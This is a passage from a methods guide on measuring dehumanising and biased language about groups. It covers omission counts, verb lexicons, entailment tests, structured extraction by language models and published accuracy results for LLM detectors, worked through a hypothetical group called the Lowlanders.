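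3. Count each item against the number of times the writer had an opportunity to include it. For a name, that may be every person mentioned. For an agent, it is every harm described.
4. Report the difference between the groups with an interval.

Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, offer a way to build the list in step 2 from the texts themselves. They generate texts from paired prompts, group phrases with the same content words, and score each phrase by the logarithm of its frequency in the first group's texts divided by its frequency in the second's. Scores can be negative, so a phrase that is much rarer in the first group's texts scores clearly below zero. If a phrase never appears in one group's texts, its score is infinite, and they substitute the largest finite value they observed. They then rank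 passages by the total score of their phrases so that experts can read the most distinctive ones. Someone looking for omissions should start at the bottom of that ranking, with the passages most typical of the control group, because whatever the model left out of the Lowlanders' texts will be there. In their example, "inspiring" may replace "reliable" in texts about a group.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for 200 profiles of Lowlanders and 200 of townspeople, each about 100 words long, from matching prompts. Two readers, who see the profiles with the group names masked, record five items. The difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ opportunities, has an approximate 95% interval of

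(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

| Item | Lowlanders | Townspeople | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a personal name | 150 of 200 (75%) | 184 of 200 (92%) | -17 (-24 to -10) |
| Speaks in quotation | 62 of 200 (31%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | -4 (-13 to 5) |
| Feels a secondary emotion | 48 of 200 (24%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | -21 (-30 to -12) |
| Feels a primary emotion | 96 of 200 (48%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | -2 (-12 to 8) |
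| Harm has a named agent | 32 of 80 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | -30 (-48 to -12) |

The model gives Lowlanders fewer names and fewer secondary emotions, but about as many primary emotions, so their profiles don't lack feeling in general. The result for quotation is inconclusive because the interval runs from a 13-point gap against the Lowlanders to a 5-point gap in their favour.

The last row shows why the denominator matters. The Lowlanders' profiles describe 80 harms and the townspeople's only 40. If the researcher had divided by the number of profiles instead, the shares with a named agent would have been 16% and 14%, and Lowlanders would have seemed slightly better off. But when something bad happens to a Lowlander, the profiles usually don't name who did it. The higher number of harms in the Lowlanders' profiles is a separate finding.

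With five comparisons, there is about a 23% chance that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero by luck, if the items were independent and the groups didn't differ. Using 99% intervals reduces this to about 5%, and the intervals for the three clear gaps in the table still exclude zero. A more serious problem is that profiles from the same prompt resemble one another. As with variants of a single anchor, it is safer to resample whole scenarios and to use many of them. Readers should also mark each agent as named in the same clause, named elsewhere or absent, since someone reading the whole profile may be able to identify an agent named elsewhere but not one who is absent.

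### Summaries, and omissions that both groups share

Summaries need a slightly different count because every summary leaves something out. For each harm in the source that has a named agent, the researcher records whether the summary drops the event, keeps it with the agent, or keeps it without the agent. If a summary turns "Soldiers removed Lowlanders" into (f), it has kept the event without the agent. The researcher can then compare the share of kept events that lost their agents across the groups harmed. A short summary may have good reason to drop an event, but length alone wouldn't explain why it names who harmed townspeople but not who harmed Lowlanders.

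Some recent systems try to list omissions in news automatically. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a language model sorted omissions that another system had identified in 500 English and 500 Chinese news articles into eight main types, including missing context, missing consequences and missing accountability. Missing accountability covers articles that leave out who acted, as well as articles that name everyone involved but never address who was responsible. Because models produced both the omissions and the categories, the list is useful for helping a human coder decide what to look for but is weak evidence of how common each type is.

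Comparing two groups, or two newspapers, can't reveal what both lack. If the model never gave anyone a reason for acting, the gap between Lowlanders and townspeople would be zero. *NewsLens* (2026) looks for such shared omissions by having language models write a progressive and a conservative framing of the same story and then list what neither mentions. For stories about Kashmir, the list regularly included independent checks on casualty figures and the long-term prospects for diplomacy. The test covered only 15 runs, which the paper says is too few for statistical conclusions. It also relies on a model to identify what is missing, and a model that leaves Lowlanders' feelings out of a profile may also leave them off the list. People who know the group, including Lowlanders themselves, should therefore help draw up the list of what the writer could have said.

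## How to read roles, negation and stance directly

To find out who attacked whom, or whether a writer denies a slur, a researcher can analyse each sentence directly instead of measuring its similarity to others. A parser can pick out the subject, verb and object. An entailment model can test whether the sentence implies a given statement. A language model can fill in a form that records who says what about whom. Each method distinguishes some of the sentences that a similarity score confuses, but each also makes its own errors.

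### Looking up the verb in a lexicon

In "Lowlanders attacked townspeople", a parser marks "Lowlanders" as the subject of the verb and "townspeople" as its object. A program then looks up "attack" in a lexicon of connotation frames, which are ratings of what a verb implies about its subject and object. The University of Washington's *Connotation Frames* lexicon, by Rashkin and colleagues, covers about 950 of the 1,000 most common transitive verbs in the *New York Times*. It combines the answers of 15 annotators on 12 aspects of each verb, including how the writer seems to regard the subject and the object. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasettio and colleagues, 2017) extended the lexicon to power and agency. *Measuring the Power and Agency of Movie Characters* (New, 2018) gives the example that someone who "demands" has more power than someone who "implores".

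*Riveter* (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023) combines the lexicons for sentiment, power and agency in one software tool. According to *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (2025), the tool finds the people and groups in a text, links different references to the same one, parses the grammar and assigns the scores. The linking step matters because a report that opens with "Lowlanders" may continue with "They attacked townspeople", and without the link the Lowlanders would not get the score for the attack.

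A basic lookup of subject, verb and object gives these results for the six sentences:

| Sentence | Result for the Lowlanders |
|---|---|
| (a) "Lowlanders are vermin" | none, because "are" has no object |
| (b) "Lowlanders are not vermin" | none, for the same reason |
| (c) "The senator called Lowlanders vermin, and was wrong" | object of "called"; "vermin" plays no part |
| (d) "Lowlanders attacked townspeople" | subject of "attacked", writer's attitude -0.6 |
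| (e) "Townspeople attacked Lowlanders" | object of "attacked", writer's attitude 0.23 |
| (f) "Lowlanders were removed" | none, because the sentence names no agent |

The lookup handles (d) and (e) correctly, which no symmetric co-occurrence count can do. It misses the insult in (a) and treats (c) the same as "The senator called Lowlanders yesterday", which describes a phone call. A program that counts the subject of a passive verb as the verb's object can still score (f) and record that the agent is missing.

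Negation is a problem even for verbs in the lexicon. "Lowlanders did not attack townspeople" has the same subject, verb and object as (d), so a basic lookup scores it -0.6 too. Tagging negated verbs fixes this case but not "Nobody believes that Lowlanders attacked townspeople", where "nobody" negates "believes" rather than "attacked".

Averaging the scores also hides the roles the parser recovered. If Lowlanders are the attackers in 28% of reports and the victims in 72%, their average for "attack" is about zero, the same as for a group whose verbs are all neutral. A write-up should give the counts for each role as well as the average.

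The main weakness is coverage. Mendelsohn and colleagues extracted every subject-verb-object triple that contained a label for LGBTQ people, but warned that triples exclude much of what a newspaper prints about a group. The loss is worse in short texts. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) adapted Mendelsohn and colleagues' framework to single posts. It used 906 dehumanising posts and 906 others, from a collection designed to be hard for hate-speech detectors. One measure flagged a post if its words were unpleasant on average and its verbs implied a negative view of the group. Judging by the published scores, it caught only 26 of the 906 dehumanising posts. The agency measure caught 103 but wrongly flagged 135 of the others. Requiring all four signs of dehumanisation at once caught three.

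Many of the insults in that collection call people rats or insects, as (a) does, and a list of transitive verbs can't detect them. Verb lexicons work well on long texts that describe what people do, such as crime reports and fiction, but poorly on slogans.

Combining measures can also make a result harder to interpret. *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (Baes, Raszewski and colleagues, 2026) applied an extended version of the framework to forums for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Words for women showed a small overall increase in dehumanisation, but no single dimension reliably separated women from men, because forum users described both in dehumanising terms. That increase therefore doesn't show which dimension, if any, sets women apart.

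### Testing what a text entails

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text should also accept the statement. An entailment model takes a text and a statement and gives a probability to each of three answers: entailed, contradicted, or neutral, which means that the text settles nothing. The researcher writes the statements once and tests every sentence against them. The correct answers for the six sentences are:

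| Sentence | "Lowlanders are vermin" | "Lowlanders attacked townspeople" | "Someone removed Lowlanders" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | entailed | neutral | neutral |
| (b) | contradicted | neutral | neutral |
| (c) | contradicted | neutral | neutral |
| (d) | neutral | entailed | neutral |
| (e) | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| (f) | neutral | neutral | entailed |

A perfect model would therefore separate insult from denial and attacker from victim, and recognize the writer's view of a quotation. Without "and was wrong", sentence (c) would be neutral about whether Lowlanders are vermin, while "The senator was right to call Lowlanders vermin" would entail that they are. The researcher should record all three probabilities. A score based only on entailment would treat a firm denial like an unrelated sentence, since neither entails the insult.

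Even a perfect entailment model would miss some dehumanising language. "Lowlanders are swarming over the border" doesn't entail that they are vermin, although the verb suggests it. The researcher could instead test a statement such as "The writer describes Lowlanders as if they were vermin", but that is about the text's wording, and entailment models mostly learn from statements about events. Missing agents are also hard to detect. Sentence (f) is neutral about "Soldiers removed Lowlanders" and about the same statement with any other agent, so the researcher would have to test every candidate to show that the text names none.

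Real models also take shortcuts. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues found that the people who wrote standard training examples often made contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never", so a model can learn to answer "contradicted" whenever a statement contains such a word. This is a particular risk with "Lowlanders are not human", where the negative word is part of the insult. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that models such as BERT tended to accept any statement whose words all appeared in the text. If the text said "Lowlanders were attacked by townspeople", such a model would wrongly accept "Lowlanders attacked townspeople", because the text contains all three words in the same order.

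Those results come from older models, and newer ones may no longer rely on the shortcuts. *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms* (Jacas, Winchester and colleagues, 2025) tested two entailment-trained models, RoBERTa-large-MNLI and BART-large-MNLI, alongside chat models on 64 technical terms with examples of their use. Chat models, especially Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude, were best at using context. The test didn't isolate negation or roles, so it is still worth running the minimal-pair audit on an entailment model before using it.

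### Recording each part of a statement separately

A language model can handle (a) to (f) with a single set of instructions if it fills in a form instead of answering one question. The form needs the target, the predicate (what someone says of the target), its polarity (whether the speaker affirms or denies it), the speaker, and the writer's stance towards the predicate. For events it also needs the agent and the patient, with "not stated" as a permitted answer. With the Lowlanders as the target, the correct entries are:

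| Sentence | Predicate | Polarity | Speaker | Writer's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | are vermin | affirmed | writer | endorses |
| (b) | are vermin | denied | writer | rejects |
| (c) | are vermin | affirmed | senator | rejects |
| (d) | attacked townspeople (agent) | affirmed | writer | endorses |
| (e) | townspeople attacked them (patient) | affirmed | writer | endorses |
| (f) | someone removed them (patient, agent not stated) | affirmed | writer | endorses |

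In the last three rows, "endorses" means only that the writer presents the event as fact.

Polarity and stance need separate columns because they can differ. In "The senator denied that Lowlanders are vermin, and was wrong", the senator denies the predicate and the writer endorses it. A model that only answers "Does this text dehumanise Lowlanders?" has to work out both, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. With separate entries, a researcher can see, for example, that a model handles "not" well but often mistakes quoted claims for the writer's own.

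The model should also quote the words that support each entry, so a program can check that they appear in the text. The model needs the surrounding paragraph too, because the sentence before (f) may name the soldiers, and the sentence after an insult may show that the writer was joking.

A language model has one advantage over a parser, which identifies grammatical subjects, because subjects are not always agents. Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, compare "This author writes easily" with "This passage writes easily". Both nouns are subjects, but the author does the writing and the passage is what gets written. In "Lowlanders frighten easily", the Lowlanders are patients, because they are the ones being frightened. The researchers asked 14 models whether nouns such as "nurse" and "vase" were typically agents or patients, and compared the answers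 with ratings from 19 people. The correlation was 0.94 for GPT-3's text-davinci-003 and at most 0.65 for the other models. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.97. Counts of how often each noun was a subject in a large parsed collection correlated with the human ratings at only 0.76. So in 2023 a good language model could judge a noun's typical role better than grammatical counts could.

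### How accurately language models detect dehumanisation

In the main evaluations to date, models had to give an overall verdict instead of separate entries for polarity, speaker and stance. These evaluations are still the best evidence of which texts and target groups cause errors.

Saffari and colleagues gave four models two tasks. In the first, the 906 dehumanising posts were mixed with 906 other posts, about half of which were hateful in other ways. In the second, all the other posts were hateful. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but its accuracy depended heavily on the instructions.

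| Instructions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, without examples | 68.8% | 54.2% |
| Five examples; only "blatant" counts as yes | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| The same, with five different examples | 80.6% | 71.5% |
| First five examples plus an explanation; only "blatant" counts | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| The same; "subtle" counts too | 66.3% | 53.0% |

Changing the five examples lowered the score on the second task by seven points, a gap as large as some researchers would report between two models. GPT-4.1 mini stayed between 48% and 51% on both tasks whatever the instructions. A researcher therefore can't assume that any well-known chatbot will do, or that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

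The published scores also show which errors Claude made in its best run on the second task. It missed about 73 of the 906 dehumanising posts but wrongly flagged 318 of the other 906. The false alarms were concentrated in certain types of hate:

| Type of hateful post | Posts | Claude wrongly flagged | Mistral-7B wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation (open insults) | 652 | 43% | 80% |
| Animosity (implicit abuse) | 209 | 9% | 52% |
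| Threats | 36 | 47% | 92% |
| Support for hateful groups or acts | 9 | 0% | 33% |

These models often classified hostility as dehumanisation. A count based on them would be too high for any group that attracts many ordinary insults. People also find the two hard to tell apart, so some of the errors may reflect debatable labels.

Errors also varied by target group. Claude's scores were fairly even across the ten most common targets, though slightly lower for trans people and women. The other three models did much worse on posts about women, Muslims and trans people. Mistral tended to miss dehumanisation of refugees and South Asians, and to wrongly flag it in posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people. Claude missed more posts about lesbians and immigrants than about most other groups.

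These group comparisons are rough. Saffari and colleagues divided each group's errors by all the posts about that group, so a group with more dehumanising posts in the sample had more chances for a miss. They also tested only whether each error rate was above zero, which a single error is enough to show. But other studies point the same way. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that models systematically under-detect bias against some groups and have particular trouble with texts that target several at once. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), researchers told models to judge hate speech as a member of the target group or as an outsider. Models with the insider persona missed fewer hateful posts, while those with the outsider persona, with one exception, raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

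*Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence by type of dehumanisation. Three crowdworkers labelled each of 16,000 English and German posts from Twitter and Reddit. The categories divide each of Haslam's two forms into explicit comparisons ("they are robots") and implicit ones ("they have no feelings"). Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.58 for English comparisons with animals but only 0.29 for both implicit forms. People disagree too much about the implicit forms for any model to match their labels closely.

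They scored models by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of relevant posts caught. Most models did best on explicit animal comparisons in English, but GPT-4.1 without examples did best on implicit mechanistic language, scoring 0.72. With 20 examples, it averaged 0.73 across the four types. After training on the labelled posts, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.77 in its 70-billion-parameter version and 0.76 in its 8-billion-parameter version, so a small trained model can be a good choice for a large archive. Models trained on one language did about as well on explicit comparisons in the other.

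Most of the trained models made the same familiar errors. On implicit language, they flagged sarcastic rebuttals and a post denying that certain people were "brainless sheep". On explicit mechanistic language, they often missed sexual objectification. They did learn that a post about real earthworms isn't an insult, so they weren't simply reacting to animal words.

These studies tested models from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones are much stronger. The figures are therefore more useful for knowing which errors to look for than for predicting how often a new model will make them. Consistent answers can also still be wrong. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concludes that large models are often more consistent than crowdworkers but not always more accurate.

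### Combining a language model with similarity

Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, tested whether sentence similarity still helps once a language model has processed the text. They studied metaphors for immigrants in US tweets from 2018 and 2019, covering seven concepts: animals, vermin, parasites, water, war, commodities and physical pressure.

A language model listed the metaphorical expressions in each tweet and assigned each to a concept. The first score for a concept was

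number of expressions / ln(number of words + 1)

A six-word tweet with one water metaphor gets a first score of 1/ln 7, or 0.51. The second score is the cosine between the tweet's embedding and the average embedding of several short anchors, such as "They flood in" for water. Using the word "water" alone favoured literal uses, such as migrants crossing the sea, so the researchers wrote 104 anchors that suggest the metaphor and little else. The combined score is the sum of the two.

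To test the scores, Mendelsohn and Budak selected 1,600 tweets, 200 for each concept and 200 for metaphor of any kind. A fifth of each set came from tweets in which an earlier run of GPT-4-Turbo had found no such metaphor, so the test could reveal misses. In all, 617 people took part, with about eight labelling each tweet. Their agreement was only 0.32, compared with 0.67 between the two researchers on 80 tweets, so Mendelsohn and Budak kept the share of people who saw a metaphor instead of a majority verdict. In the main test, a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of the people who labelled it saw a metaphor.

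| Method | AUROC, all concepts | AUROC, vermin only | Rank correlation with the share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 0.625 | 0.697 | 0.260 |
| GPT-4-Turbo alone, with concept descriptions | 0.702 | 0.599 | 0.529 |
| Both | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.504 |

Similarity was the weakest method overall, but adding it to the strongest method raised AUROC for all three language models and both prompts tested. An AUROC of 0.746 is high enough for a reading list but too low for automatic labels.

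However, the rank correlation did not rise, probably because the language model finds no metaphor in many tweets and scores them all zero. AUROC counts such ties as half right, so it improves if similarity orders the tied tweets even slightly better than chance. That small gain may not outweigh the noise that similarity adds elsewhere. Similarity may therefore be most useful for choosing which of the texts scored zero to read.

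For vermin, similarity alone beat GPT-4-Turbo, perhaps because the two methods used different definitions. The prompt described vermin as small animals such as rats and cockroaches. The annotators' instructions also counted words like "dirty", "diseased" and "virus", and the anchors included "They are dirty" and "They are a virus". A better description in the prompt might have closed the gap. Requiring 90% of a tweet's readers to agree that it was metaphorical raised the combined method's AUROC from 0.746 to 0.859.

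Mendelsohn and Budak then scored 400,000 tweets. Conservatives' tweets scored higher on all seven concepts, most clearly on war and water. Among liberals, tweets by those further left scored higher on animals, vermin and parasites. To find out why, they read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each concept. Some used the metaphors plainly, for example by describing a "wave" of immigrants. Some were sympathetic, such as one protesting that the authorities hunted and caged immigrants like animals. Others quoted opponents to criticise them, or turned the metaphor on them.

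The protest about hunting and caging scored 0.916 for animals, and a hostile tweet that compared immigrants to chickens scored 1.031. A tweet reporting that the president had called immigrants an infestation scored 0.920 for vermin. All three scores are correct by the study's own standard, because its annotators had to judge the language and ignore the author's stance. Assenmacher and colleagues instead told annotators to highlight only comparisons that the writer endorsed. The same score could therefore be correct under one set of instructions and wrong under the other, so a reader should check what the annotators had to judge before trusting an accuracy figure.

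### From a cheap screen to an estimate of what it missed

A researcher who can run a language model on every sentence that mentions the group doesn't need to filter them by similarity. With a larger archive, the researcher can use similarity to choose what to label first. Assenmacher and colleagues found their posts this way. They turned survey questions about dehumanisation into anchors, such as one calling the target group childish in its decisions, and used three encoders to pick the closest posts. They also tried sentences written by Llama 3.1 and posts from older datasets as anchors. The table gives the share of retrieved posts that most annotators judged dehumanising.

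| Type | Survey anchors | Llama anchors | Older datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit animalistic | 54% | 21% | 16% |
| Explicit mechanistic | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| Implicit animalistic | 75% | 54% | not used |
| Implicit mechanistic | 40% | 65% | not used |

Neither new set of anchors was best for every type, so a screen should use several sets. These figures show how much of the retrieved material was relevant, but not how much relevant material the screen missed. To find that out, someone has to read sentences the screen did not retrieve.

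Suppose an archive has 100,000 sentences about Lowlanders, and the researcher wants to count those in which the writer endorses a degrading description. The screen flags 2,000. A language model fills in the form for all of these and for 2,000 sentences drawn at random from the other 98,000. People who can't see the model's answers then read 200 flagged sentences that it marked as degrading, 200 that it cleared, and the whole random sample.

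| Part of the archive | Sentences | Read by people | Degrading | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the model said yes | 800 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Flagged, but the model said no | 1,200 | 200 | 4 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 294 |

The screen and the model together found 600 of an estimated 918 degrading sentences, or 65%. But the last row is based on only six sentences, and its 95% interval runs from about 108 to 640. The share found could therefore be from 47% to 82%, even before allowing for error in the other rows. If the readers had found none in the random sample, up to about 150 could still be missing, because a sample of 2,000 can't rule out a rate of 3 in 2,000.

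People need to read the whole random sample because degrading sentences are so rare. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the 98,000 sentences would produce 980 false alarms, more than three times the estimated number of real cases. Reading the sample also shows which real cases the model missed, and these may suggest new anchors or a clearer prompt. The researcher then needs a fresh sample to test the improved version, because the old one helped shape it.

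Experts can save time by reviewing only the sentences on which two models disagree, where their effort is most likely to change a label. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) uses this method, with two leading language models as annotators and experts settling their disagreements. But both models may mistake the same sarcastic rebuttal for an insult, and then no expert sees it. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of the sentences on which the models agree.

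At least two people should read each sentence in the checks, and the write-up should report how often they agreed. If they often disagree, the researcher can give one estimate for sentences that at least one reader judged degrading and another for sentences that every reader judged degrading.

To compare groups, a researcher needs to check the model's accuracy on each group separately. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 degrading statements about Lowlanders and 100 about refugees, and the model misses 10 of the first and 30 of the second. The raw counts are 90 and 70, so the newspaper seems kinder to refugees only because the model is worse at spotting degrading statements about them. With enough human labels for each group, the researcher can correct both counts before comparing them. A quicker test is to swap only the groups' names in a few hundred sentences and run the model again. If its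 answers change, the model is reacting to the names.
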